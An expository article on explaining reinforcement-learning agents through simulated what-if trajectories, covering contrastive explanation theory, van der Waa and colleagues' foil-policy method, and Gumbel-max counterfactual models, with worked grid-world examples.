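# Imagined what-if trajectories as explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

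## Agents, learned models and what-if questions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward that scores the result. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) lists games, autonomous driving, healthcare and robotics among the uses of reinforcement learning. What the agent has learned is usually stored in a neural network with a very large number of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why the agent, for example, turned left at a given moment. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain such decisions. One family of methods does this by simulation. These methods go back to the moment of the left turn, replace it with a right turn, run the environment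 forward and show what would have followed.

### States, rewards and Q-values

The usual formal description of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state (or the probabilities of the possible next states) for each state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise its return, which from time t onward is

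G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

and so on to the end of the run. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The Q-value of an action a in a state s is the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with a good estimate of every Q-value can act well by taking the action with the highest one.

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid with a wall in the centre cell. The exit is the middle cell of the right-hand column. Reaching it gives a reward of 16, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.5, which is lower than usual but keeps the arithmetic short. If the agent goes right, it can reach the exit on its third move, so the Q-value of "right" is 0.5² × 16 = 4. If it goes up, it needs at least five moves in all, so the Q-value of "up" is 0.5⁴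 × 16 = 1. The agent therefore goes right, the action with the higher Q-value.

The two numbers rank the actions correctly, but several different futures have a value of 1. After a step up, the agent could continue round the top of the wall or turn back and take the lower route. Both ways take five moves and are worth 1. Other grids can produce the same value for different reasons. If the wall is removed and a puddle with a reward of −3 is put in the cell above the start, the agent enters the puddle on its first move and reaches the exit on its third, for a total of −3 + 4 = 1. If the puddle is replaced with a rotten floor that gives way three times in four and ends the run, the agent has a one-in-four chance of receiving 4, so the value is again 1. The Q-value is the same for a long dry walk, a short wet one and a probable fall, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent would presumably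 want to know which to expect.

The way agents learn these numbers shows where the information goes. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It looks up the best Q-value in s′, discounts it, adds r, and moves its old estimate a fraction α (the learning rate) of the way towards the result. In the grid with the wall, the best Q-value in the cell above the start is 2, so repeated updates pull the estimate for "up" towards 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The update uses only the new state's value, so the estimate does not record which cell the agent arrived in. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, still outputs only one number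 for each action, although its inner layers may carry more information.

### Agents with and without a world model

An agent that learns by this rule alone is model-free, meaning it never learns to predict where an action will take it. Saulières describes model-based methods as using the environment's dynamics, meaning its transition and reward functions, to obtain the policy. If nobody has written those dynamics down, the agent or its designers can learn them from recorded experience. The result is a world model, a function that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. For the grid, it would map "start, up" to the cell above the start. Given that cell and the policy's next action, it predicts the following cell, and this can be repeated for any number of steps.

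Such a chain of states and actions is a rollout. It is a what-if rollout if it starts from a state the agent visited but with an action the agent did not choose. A simulator written by programmers can also produce what-if rollouts, as can the real environment if someone can reset it. A learned model, however, may predict the environment's behavior inaccurately. Saulières describes a method by Hein, Hentschel and colleagues that trains a policy of if–then rules on neural-network world models, and notes that models which approximate the real dynamics badly can lead the agent to a wrong policy. An explanation drawn from such a model would also be wrong, because it would show a future that the action does not lead to.

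A world model therefore complements a Q-value, which gives the worth of an action but not the events that follow it. The world model predicts those events but assigns them no worth. A rollout of the events does not necessarily show what the agent considered in arriving at its Q-value. A simulator placed beside a model-free agent can show exactly where "up" leads even though the agent never computed it. Such explanations are post-hoc, meaning that someone produces them after training, by means that played no part in the decision. Gajcin and Dusparic contrast them with intrinsically explainable models, such as small decision trees, whose structure a person can inspect directly. They class the existing methods that contrast the outcomes of actions as post-hoc.

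### Why this rather than that

The case for including an alternative action in an explanation comes largely from outside computer science. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, starting from more than 250 publications. His first main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why an event happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, even when they do not mention an alternative. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what occurred the fact and the alternative that did not occur the foil.

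What counts as a good answer depends on the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good reply if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but a bad one if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. The same is true of the agent in the grid. To explain why it went right rather than up, one would point to the two extra moves that going up requires. To explain why it went right rather than standing still, one would point to the exit and its reward, and the length of the upper route would be irrelevant.

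Lipton made the requirement precise with his Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. This makes explanation easier in one respect, since the explainer can leave out everything the two cases share. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Mentioning six legs is enough to explain why the program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", although six legs do not make an animal a beetle. He also complains that most work in artificial intelligence on contrastive questions gives two complete accounts without extracting the difference between them. The complaint applies with some force to what-if rollouts, because a viewer shown two simulated futures side by side still has to find the difference between fact and foil.

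Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, dispute that all why-questions have a foil. They hold that some ask about a plain fact, come from curiosity, and call for an unbroken causal chain. Their objection matters little here, because they also hold that contrastive questions typically arise when something unexpected happens, which is generally the case when a person is puzzled by an agent's move. I think it is a more serious problem in practice that people often leave the foil unspoken. Miller grants that it may be hard or even infeasible to elicit.

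Some experimental evidence suggests that simulating the foil suits the way people reason. In an experiment that Miller reports, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked the eyes of participants who judged whether one ball's collision with another had caused the outcome. The participants' gaze followed the path the ball would have taken without the collision. However, colliding balls are very different from trained agents, and the experiment studied how people judge causes, not whether they benefit from simulations that a machine makes for them.

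### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a supposition contrary to what happened. In reinforcement learning, the word refers to at least three different kinds of change, and papers that use it may have little else in common.

A what-if rollout, in the strict sense, keeps the state and changes the action. In the grid, this means leaving the agent at the start, making it go up, and then letting its policy take over. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this with a method named COViz, which shows the trajectory that follows from the agent's choice alongside one that follows from an alternative.

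One can instead alter the state until the agent chooses a different action. Adding a wall in the cell to the right of the start would make a sensible agent go up, so the grid with that wall is a counterfactual state. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the real state and in which the policy chooses a different, specified action. They generate such states as images of Atari games. In their Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but when one enemy is removed from the image, it moves right. These explanations don't show what happens after the action, and Olson and colleagues leave the long-term effects of following a policy to later work.

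This usage comes from supervised learning, where the standard example is a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change in the application. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that it transfers badly to agents. An agent's action depends not only on the features of the current state but also on goals, preferences between objectives and unexpected events, and it is usually part of a longer plan. Two states that look alike can also be many moves apart. They therefore propose widening the notion to include changes to things such as the agent's goal. For example, a robot taxi that takes a long route might explain that it is going to collect a second passenger, and that on the same roads it would have taken the short route if its goal had been to deliver the first.

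The remaining sense changes the starting point of the run. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, pause the agent at a random moment, let a separate exploratory policy steer it for a fixed number of steps into an unusual part of the environment, and then hand control back. The viewer watches how the agent copes. Because the exploratory policy uses legal moves, the agent can reach every such state, which is not guaranteed if one edits the state directly. Frost and colleagues call these "counterfactual states" too, although their procedure does not require the agent to choose differently there. They want to show behaviour under conditions that training did not cover, and they need no foil to do so.

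Miller's review distinguishes a foil, which is an alternative to the event one wants to explain, from the counterfactuals in theories of causation, which are alternatives to the event's causes. If the event is the agent's choice of an action, Olson and colleagues vary the causes and observe the choice, while a what-if rollout assumes the other choice and follows its consequences. Those consequences come after the choice, so they cannot have produced it. They can bear on the agent's reasons only if the agent took account of them when it chose, or if the training that shaped it had already done so. In the grid, the length of the detour kept the Q-value of "up" down to 1 during training, but this does not establish whether the agent foresees the detour. Amitai and colleagues present COViz as an answer to "what if?" and acknowledge that it does not explicitly answer "why?", though a user may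 infer something about the agent's preferences from what it passed over.

Research on such rollouts is still a small part of the field. Saulières sorted the literature, with 2024 as the cutoff year, by what each method explains. He counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action, and 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. Six of the 13 compare the agent's sequence with a counterfactual one. That count depends somewhat on his categories, since he classes COViz as an explanation of single actions, along with four other works that present an action's expected outcome as a sequence. Adding all five would still give only eleven. Saulières suspects the imbalance comes from research on classifiers, which have single decisions and overall behaviour to explain but no sequences.

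### Helping a person and matching the agent's reasons

We can judge any what-if rollout by whether it helps a person understand, predict or correct the agent, and by whether it matches the reasons for which the agent acted. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the decision. Saulières cites a similar division by F. Yang, Du and colleagues between persuasibility, which concerns the user's satisfaction, and fidelity, which concerns agreement with the model's decision process. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, separates explanation from justification. A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision good and need not describe how anyone reached it. He allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve better when the aim is to win a user's trust. This may be tolerable for a product designer,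 but it is a poor principle for anyone who wants to know whether the agent is safe to use.

A what-if rollout can be accurate and still mislead a viewer about why the agent acted. Suppose two agents can see the whole grid, both go right from the start, and both would behave the same way after a step up. The first has Q-values that respond to the layout, so it would go up if a wall closed the lower route. The second has only learned to go right from that corner, because the lower route was the short one in every grid it trained on, so it would still go right and walk into the wall. A good simulator correctly predicts the same what-if rollout for both, in which the agent reaches the exit in five moves instead of three. A viewer will naturally conclude that the agent went right to save two moves, which is a fair description of the first agent but a false one of the second.

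An explanation can just as easily be faithful without being useful. A complete printout of a network's parameters and activations includes everything that produced the action, but hardly anyone could learn anything from it. Faithfulness and usefulness therefore need separate evidence, and even usefulness often goes untested. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 include a user study. A user study on the original grid also couldn't be used to distinguish the two agents. Participants who believed that the agent was saving moves would predict both agents correctly, and would be wrong about the second only once the wall was added.

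## How a what-if question becomes a pair of simulated futures

Comparing fact and foil first requires turning a question in ordinary language into two runs of a simulator. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for the whole process, from the user's question to a sentence that answers it.

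The example is a grid in which the agent must travel from the bottom left corner to a goal at the top right, past a forest, some traps and a monster. Every move brings a small penalty, which is slightly larger for a move into the forest, and reaching the goal brings a large reward. The monster starts to chase the agent once the agent enters the dangerous part of the grid. The run ends with a large penalty if the agent steps into a trap or comes next to the monster. The agent's state contains its coordinates and whether a forest, a trap or the monster occupies a neighbouring tile. Moves usually succeed but occasionally take the agent somewhere else.

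A user sees the agent go up and then right, and asks why it doesn't go right until it hits a wall and then go up. This proposed alternative, called the foil, is a rule for a sequence of moves, so changing a single action would not answer the question. The method builds a second policy that tries to follow the rule, simulates it and the agent's learned policy from the same state, and reports how the two futures differ.

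### A bonus for the actions the user asked about

The simulation needs the environment's transition function, T. If nobody has written T down, the designers can train a world model to take its place, but the agent does not use this model when it acts.

The agent's own Q-values, written Q_t, favour the learned route. To represent the user's question, van der Waa and colleagues add a second value function, Q_I, which gives value only to the actions the user asked about. In the example, "right" receives a bonus in every simulated state until there is a wall to the agent's right, and from then on "up" receives it. The sum

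Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

yields the foil policy, once the agent's usual rule for picking actions operates on Q_f instead of Q_t.

The bonus has to be large enough to change the agent's choice. The paper gives no figures for its grid, so suppose that at the start Q_t is 8 for "up" and 5 for "right". The bonus must then exceed 3. A bonus of 2 raises "right" to only 7, so the agent still goes up. A bonus of 3.3 raises it to 8.3, so the agent goes right. The 8.3 is used only to rank the actions, not to forecast reward. The bonus doesn't move the traps or the monster, so going right is as dangerous as before.

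For the size of the bonus, the paper prints the following formula, in which γ is the agent's discount factor and γ_f a separate one for the user's request:

R_I(s, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) · w · [R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

Here a_f is the action the user asked about, a_t is the action the agent learned to take in s, w is a weight that shrinks with distance, and ε is a positive number that sets how strongly the requested action should be favored. Q_I is then learned in simulation from the reward R_I.

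The bracket in this formula seems to be the wrong way round. It should measure how much a_f has to catch up, but it is negative whenever the requested action has the lower reward. If "right" led into the forest at a cost of 2 and "up" cost 1, the bracket would be −2 − (−1) = −1, and the supposed bonus would make the agent less inclined to go right. The bracket also compares immediate rewards, whereas the agent chooses by Q-values. A version that does what the authors ask for, which is that Q_f for the requested action should exceed Q_t for the learned one, sets the bonus directly:

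Q_I(s, a_f) = w · (1 + ε) · [Q_t(s, a_t) − Q_t(s, a_f)]

With w = 1, ε = 0.1 and a gap of 3, this gives the bonus of 3.3 used above.

### How the request fades with distance

A user who asks about the next few moves presumably does not want to rewrite the agent's behaviour everywhere. The weight w limits the request to the neighbourhood of the state in question:

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

where d is the distance between that state and the simulated one, and σ sets how quickly the request fades. The weight is 1 at the starting state, 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ. This is why van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least n = 3σ steps. By then the bonus is close to nothing, Q_f is practically the same as Q_t, and the foil policy has become the learned policy again. A shorter simulation could stop while the request was still steering the agent. The rule assumes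 that each step takes the agent about one unit of distance further away. An agent that doubles back stays under the influence of the request for longer.

The foil can end well before 3σ, however. Take σ = 4 tiles and ε = 1, and suppose for simplicity that the Q-values stay at 8 for "up" and 5 for "right" in every state. If each bonus counts by itself, the corrected formula gives these values:

| Distance from start | Weight w | Bonus for "right" | Q_f for "right" | Agent's choice |
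|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 | right |
| 1 | 0.94 | 5.64 | 10.64 | right |
| 2 | 0.78 | 4.67 | 9.67 | right |
| 3 | 0.57 | 3.42 | 8.42 | right |
| 4 | 0.37 | 2.21 | 7.21 | up |
| 12 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 5.00 | up |

The agent goes right four times and then turns upward, although the simulation should run for twelve steps. In general, the agent follows the request only while w(1 + ε) is greater than 1, which means at distances below σ√ln(1 + ε). If the wall is six tiles away, the agent never reaches it, and the user sees the outcome of a plan that nobody proposed. Reaching the wall at this σ would require an ε of nearly 4.

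Van der Waa and colleagues bias the agent towards the actions the user described rather than forcing it to take them. Simpler methods force a single action and then return control to the policy. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer a bias partly because the agent may then depart from the request when this lets it carry out more of the requested actions later, for example by stepping round an obstacle to continue right. They also prefer it because the agent still chooses each action using its own selection rule, so the simulation shows how this agent would behave if it favoured the user's proposal.

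The factor γ_f is meant to control how literally the agent follows the request. According to the paper, a value near 1 permits such detours, and a value of 0 forces the requested action as long as the agent is close to the start. The printed formula does not have this effect, because it multiplies the bonus by γ_f/γ, so setting γ_f to 0 removes the bonus. The idea still works if one drops γ_f/γ from the formula and uses γ_f only to discount later bonuses when training Q_I.

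Whether to bias the agent's policy or dictate its moves depends on what the user wants to know. A biased policy suits a driving instructor who asks what the agent would do if it had a stronger preference for the right-hand lane. An engineer who wants to know what is wrong with a specific alternative route needs a simulation that follows that route move for move.

### From two paths to one sentence

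Each simulation starts from the state in question, looks up the policy's action, gets the next state from T, and repeats these two steps n times. One simulation uses the learned policy and the other uses the foil policy. If T is probabilistic, van der Waa and colleagues suggest either following the most probable transition at each step or building a Markov chain that keeps the other possibilities. The most probable path is easier to describe but can leave out the risk. If each move had a 90% chance of going as intended, a twelve-step path would go entirely as intended only 28% of the time, and the path would not show a small chance of slipping into a trap.

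The result is two lists of coordinates, which few users would want to read, so a set of classifiers translates each state into concepts, such as being next to a wall or in the forest. A second function estimates an action's outcomes, such as reaching the goal or ending up in a trap. The developers can flag each outcome as good or bad, which affects only how the explanation presents it. A template then produces a sentence describing which action the agent will mostly perform over the next n steps, what situations it will meet, and what good and bad outcomes will follow.

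For a contrastive question, the explanation uses the difference between the two paths. Suppose the learned route takes the agent past a wall, through the forest and to the goal, while the foil takes it past a wall and a trap and then next to the monster. The relative complement keeps whatever is in the first path but not the second, which here is the forest and the goal. Reporting only the difference addresses Miller's complaint that most systems give two complete accounts and leave the comparison to the reader. But the relative complement omits the monster, the most informative thing in the example, because the monster occurs only in the foil. Van der Waa and colleagues also offer the symmetric difference, which keeps what is unique to either path and would include the monster.

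Treating a path as a set also discards order, repetition and time. In the three-by-three grid of the previous section, both routes pass the inner wall and reach the exit. If these are the only two concepts, the set difference between the routes is empty, even though the agent's preference depends entirely on two extra moves. The developers would have to add a concept such as "arrives late" before the method could explain the choice. The paper's notation also needs some adjustment because it makes each element of a path a pair of complete descriptions. A literal set difference would therefore keep the whole pair even if only one concept in it differed. Producing a short list such as "forest, goal" requires breaking up the pairs first.

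### What the pilot survey measured

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 participants ready-made explanations of the agent in the forest grid to find out which kind people prefer. The explanations covered either the next action or the whole policy, and either listed all consequences or gave only the contrast with the second-best action or policy. Participants saw the explanations in pairs, chose the one that better helped them understand the agent, and then stated which properties had guided their choice. They favoured explanations that addressed the policy and gave ample information.

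The survey measured which explanations participants preferred. Participants did not have to predict the agent's next move or spot a fault in it, so the result does not show whether the preferred explanations taught them anything. The authors note that an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial, because the best action in so simple a grid was usually obvious. Participants also did not ask their own questions. The foils were the agent's second-best options, so the survey did not test how a user's question is turned into a bonus and a foil policy.

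The preference for ample information is awkward for the method, since contrasts were introduced partly to limit information. A later experiment, reported in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), gives some further reason for doubt. Participants used a decision tree to predict an agent's action in a maze. Some trees described the agent's complete policy, while others described only where it departed from a simple policy that participants had memorised. The complete trees generally did better on response time or perceived difficulty when they were no larger than the contrastive ones, and did no worse when they were larger. These trees list actions and contain no simulated futures, so the experiment is not direct evidence against what-if rollouts. It does show that a contrast can add to the reader's effort, because the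 reader has to keep the other half of the comparison in mind.

### Misread questions

Research on automated planning uses much the same sequence. A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal, using an explicit model of what each action requires and changes. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021), the user asks a question, the system derives a constraint from it and adds the constraint to the model, and the same planner solves the altered problem. The user compares the new plan with the old one and may ask again, adding further constraints. The main difference from the grid method is that the constraint is binding, so the new plan contains what the user asked for.

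Either way, the explanation depends on choosing the right foil, the alternative the user has in mind. Krarup and colleagues retell the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and said that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. Similarly, a simulation can be accurate but show an alternative the user didn't ask about.

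Questions with an incomplete foil are common. Krarup and colleagues collected 168 questions from 15 people who watched three plans being carried out. Of these, 157 began with "why", but only 35 asked why the plan used one action in a given state rather than another that the user named. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan rather than absent from it. In these questions, the user rules out an action without naming a replacement. A planner can search for a plan without that action, but a method that simulates a named alternative has to get the alternative from a source other than the question.

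Recent systems give the job of interpretation to a language model. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, applied this to an agent that controls two pumps so as to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. A language model sorts the user's question by type and then calls the appropriate tool. For "what if we set pump 1 to 2.5 volts?", the tool holds that voltage for the chosen period and afterwards returns control to the agent. For a request to behave more conservatively, it smooths the agent's actions:

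new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

With α = 0.3, a pump that is at 2 volts when the agent calls for 4 goes only to 2.6. With α above 1, the voltage overshoots the agent's target, which represents aggressive behaviour. If the user asks to try a different controller, the language model writes one in code.

Kim and colleagues tested the sorting on 90 questions they had generated. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assigned 97.5% of them to the right type when its instructions included a few examples, while the smallest model tested got 88.7% right. Most of the errors involved requests about the style of behaviour. A typical one was "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. GPT-4.1 also extracted the correct settings every time, as judged by the researchers' own convention, in which "conservative" means "changing slowly". A plant operator might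 use the word to mean keeping the tanks well away from overflowing, and would then get a simulation of slowly changing behaviour instead.

A generated controller can also run without errors but not do what the user asked. Kim and colleagues use a second language model to check whether the code matches the request and a third to suggest repairs. On ten test requests, each repeated seven times, the repair step substantially reduced both the number of attempts needed and the number of outright failures. A stronger model would presumably do better, but no model can recover a foil that the user has not expressed, so it seems sensible to describe the foil to the user in plain words before the simulation starts.

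### A wrong model and borrowed concepts

A faulty transition model does more damage in the grid method than one might expect. The method uses T to train Q_I and then again to simulate the foil policy, so one error can distort both the alternative and its predicted consequences. The error is also likely to affect fact and foil unequally. If T learned from the agent's own experience, it has seen the learned route often and the foil route rarely, perhaps only early in training. (Errors can also build up as the rollout gets longer.)

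The agent's state records the monster only when it is on a neighbouring tile, and by then the run is over. T therefore cannot track the monster's approach and can at best learn how likely the monster is to appear at each place. If that likelihood is 40% at every tile where the agent might meet it, the most probable path contains no monster. The explanation would then show the foil reaching the goal safely, and the user would conclude that the agent's detour was pointless.

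The translation into concepts can go wrong even if the simulation is perfect. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar sequence: the user proposes an alternative plan, the system runs it in the agent's model, and classifiers express the result in the user's vocabulary. In one variant of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the classifiers for 32 concepts were right 99.34% of the time on average. A twelve-state path requires 384 readings, 32 for each state, so two or three of them would be wrong. In a set difference, one false reading is enough to make a trap appear in a future that has none. Sreedharan and colleagues treat each reading as uncertain evidence, calculate how probable the explanation is, and can withhold it if the probability is too low.

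Sreedharan and colleagues also object that van der Waa and colleagues' method needs a developer to label the outcomes of actions as positive or negative, which may not always be possible, and that the developer's vocabulary may differ from the user's. Their system takes its concepts from users and reports when those concepts are too few to explain why an alternative plan fails or costs more. But they warn that explanations built from the user's concepts can easily reinforce the user's existing beliefs about the task.

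The agent may not use any of these concepts. Van der Waa and colleagues state that the agent's training is independent of the concepts and outcomes, which they count as an advantage because the method then works with any learning algorithm. The word "trap" in an explanation therefore comes from a classifier. The agent may respond to traps on neighbouring tiles, or it may only have learned low values for coordinates where its runs tended to end badly. Either way, the simulated futures and the sentence about avoiding the trap would be the same, as with the two agents in the three-by-three grid.

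The template hides this difference by putting the explanation in the first person, with phrases such as "I will come across". Users learn what T predicts and how the classifiers label it, although the explanations are meant to show which outcomes the agent "expects". This can correctly describe where each route leads, which may be all that someone choosing between routes needs. Attributing the expectation to the agent would require evidence from inside the agent, or from changes to the grid that separate the two explanations of its behaviour.

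## Changing the action while keeping chance fixed

When an environment involves chance, a user who asks "what if the agent had gone up?" may mean one of two things. They may want to know what usually happens after a step up, which a simulator can answer by running that step afresh, many times if necessary. Or they may want to know what would have happened in this particular episode, with the same gusts of wind and the same movements of the monster. In that case, the foil has to keep the chance events of the actual episode. The grid method of van der Waa and colleagues simulates afresh, since it builds both paths from transition probabilities and ignores the chance outcomes of the real run.

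### A slip that did not happen

Suppose the floor of the three-by-three grid is slippery. Each move has a hidden random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent slips on "right" if u is below 0.2 and on "up" if u is below 0.3. The agent goes right and does not slip.

Fresh simulation draws a new u for the step up, so it gives a slip chance of 0.30. This ignores something that the agent's safe move has revealed, namely that u was not below 0.2. To use that information, one needs a structural causal model, in which every quantity is a fixed function of its causes and some background noise. For an agent's environment the function is

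next state = f(state, action, u)

All the randomness is in u. Once u has a value, f determines the outcome. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory, calls the three steps of a counterfactual calculation abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background circumstances from what happened. The agent did not slip, so u lies somewhere between 0.2 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely.
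2. Change the action from "right" to "up" and leave everything else alone.
3. Predict forward under the same circumstances. "Up" slips only if u lies between 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.1 of a range of 0.8, so the chance is 0.125.

On this occasion, then, going up would have been less than half as risky as it usually is.

### Two mechanisms with the same statistics

The calculation used the rule that "up" slips when u is below 0.3. If "up" instead slips when u is above 0.7, it still slips 30% of the time, so no transition probability changes. But the range from 0.7 to 1 has length 0.3, and the remaining range of u has length 0.8, so the answer becomes 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

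Both rules have a natural reading. If u measures how dry the floor is, a low value endangers the agent whichever way it moves. If u is the direction of the wind, a gust that would topple an agent moving right may not topple one moving up.

| Slip chance of "up" | Dry or wet floor (u < 0.3) | Wind (u > 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh simulation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| On an occasion when "right" did not slip | 0.125 | 0.375 |
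| On an occasion when "right" slipped | 1 | 0 |

The two rules give the same average over occasions. "Right" holds 80% of the time, so the wet floor gives 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.30, and the wind gives 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.30. More data would not distinguish them, because each recorded move has the outcome of only one action, and telling them apart would require seeing both actions under the same u.

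The data do limit the answer to between 0.125 and 0.375, whatever the mechanism. "Right" holds and "up" slips on at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 of all occasions and on at most 0.3 of them. Dividing these bounds by 0.8, the probability that "right" holds, gives the two limits, which are the answers for the wet floor and the wind.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result for learned models. Even a generative model that exactly reproduces the distribution of outcomes for every action does not determine the counterfactual. Such a model turns internal noise into outcomes, and relabeling that noise separately for each action can change the counterfactual without changing any prediction that the data could test. A larger network or more data therefore does not remove the ambiguity.

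Replaying an episode in a hand-written simulator with the same random numbers does not always solve the problem, because the answer depends on whether the programmer wrote "u < 0.3" or "u > 0.7", even though both tests are equally likely to pass. In a video game, where the simulator is the agent's real environment, that line of code is part of how the environment works. In a simulator of a real warehouse floor, it is an assumption, and probably one that nobody made deliberately. Reusing a random seed is also unreliable. If "up" uses one more random number than "right", every later event gets a different number from the one it had in the original run.

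### How Gumbel-max models choose an answer

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, faced this ambiguity in medicine when they wanted to know whether a patient who died under one treatment policy would have lived under another. For two actions and two outcomes, epidemiologists already had a suitable assumption, called monotonicity. If "up" slips more often than "right" overall, monotonicity rules out any occasion on which "right" would slip and "up" would not. It therefore selects the wet floor, which gives the answer 0.125.

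With more than two outcomes, the choice is harder. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states, in which the state that actually followed was number 2:

| Next state | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

One can generate these probabilities by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into four intervals and checking where u falls. The counterfactual outcome is state 3 if the intervals run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but state 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. State 3 is an odd answer because the alternative action makes it less likely while leaving the observed state as likely as before.

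To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome may change from the observed state to another only if the alternative action multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. In the table, only state 4 has a higher ratio than state 2, so the outcome either stays at 2 or moves to 4.

A Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For every possible next state j, it draws a separate random number g_j from the Gumbel distribution, which one obtains as −log(−log u_j) from a uniform u_j. The next state is the j with the largest value of

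log P(j | state, action) + g_j

To generate a counterfactual, the method samples sets of g-values that would have produced the observed state, replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action, and finds the largest value again. In the example, the outcome remains state 2 with probability about 0.77 and becomes state 4 with probability about 0.23. For the slippery grid, the method gives 0.125, because counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are two outcomes.

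Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot test the choice of a Gumbel-max model. The model is appealing because its outcomes do not change without a reason, which is sensible for a wet floor but wrong for the wind. Anyone who uses it to explain an agent therefore needs to know something about how chance enters the task.

### Reviewing past episodes

Oberst and Sontag tried their method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They generated 1,000 patient histories with a near-optimal treatment policy, deleted glucose levels and diabetes status from the records, estimated transition probabilities from the rest, and trained a new policy on those estimates. Two ordinary evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, although the new policy was much worse.

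The counterfactual rollouts were similarly optimistic because they relied on the same faulty probabilities. Their advantage was that each belonged to a particular patient. In about 10% of the histories, the patient died but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. In one such history, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. A doctor could see this mistake by checking the patient's chart, which a freshly simulated patient would not have.

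Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use Gumbel-max models to search a past episode for better actions. Their explanation is an alternative sequence that differs from the real one in at most k actions and would have led to a better total reward. Checking every such sequence would take far too long, so they work backwards from the last step. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward from state s with r steps and c permitted changes left. It is the larger of two quantities:

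- keep the recorded action: R(s, a_recorded) + Σ P(s′) h(s′, r − 1, c)
- make the best change: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Each P(s′) is a counterfactual probability, conditioned on what happened at that step of the real episode. The real episode rarely determines the noise fully, so the result is a policy that specifies an action for each state the altered episode might reach. Sampling from this policy gives one or more concrete sequences. In synthetic tests, the number of different sequences for a single episode grew quickly with k when the environment was very random, which would make the explanation harder to present.

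Tsirtsis and colleagues also applied the method to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were the themes that therapists chose for the weekly sessions. Changing up to three actions improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only 20% of patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues take this as a sign that most therapists had chosen almost optimally. For one patient, whose expected outcome improved by 9.5%, the method repeatedly replaced sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially when the patient began to get worse. A clinical researcher who had worked on the original trial found this sensible.

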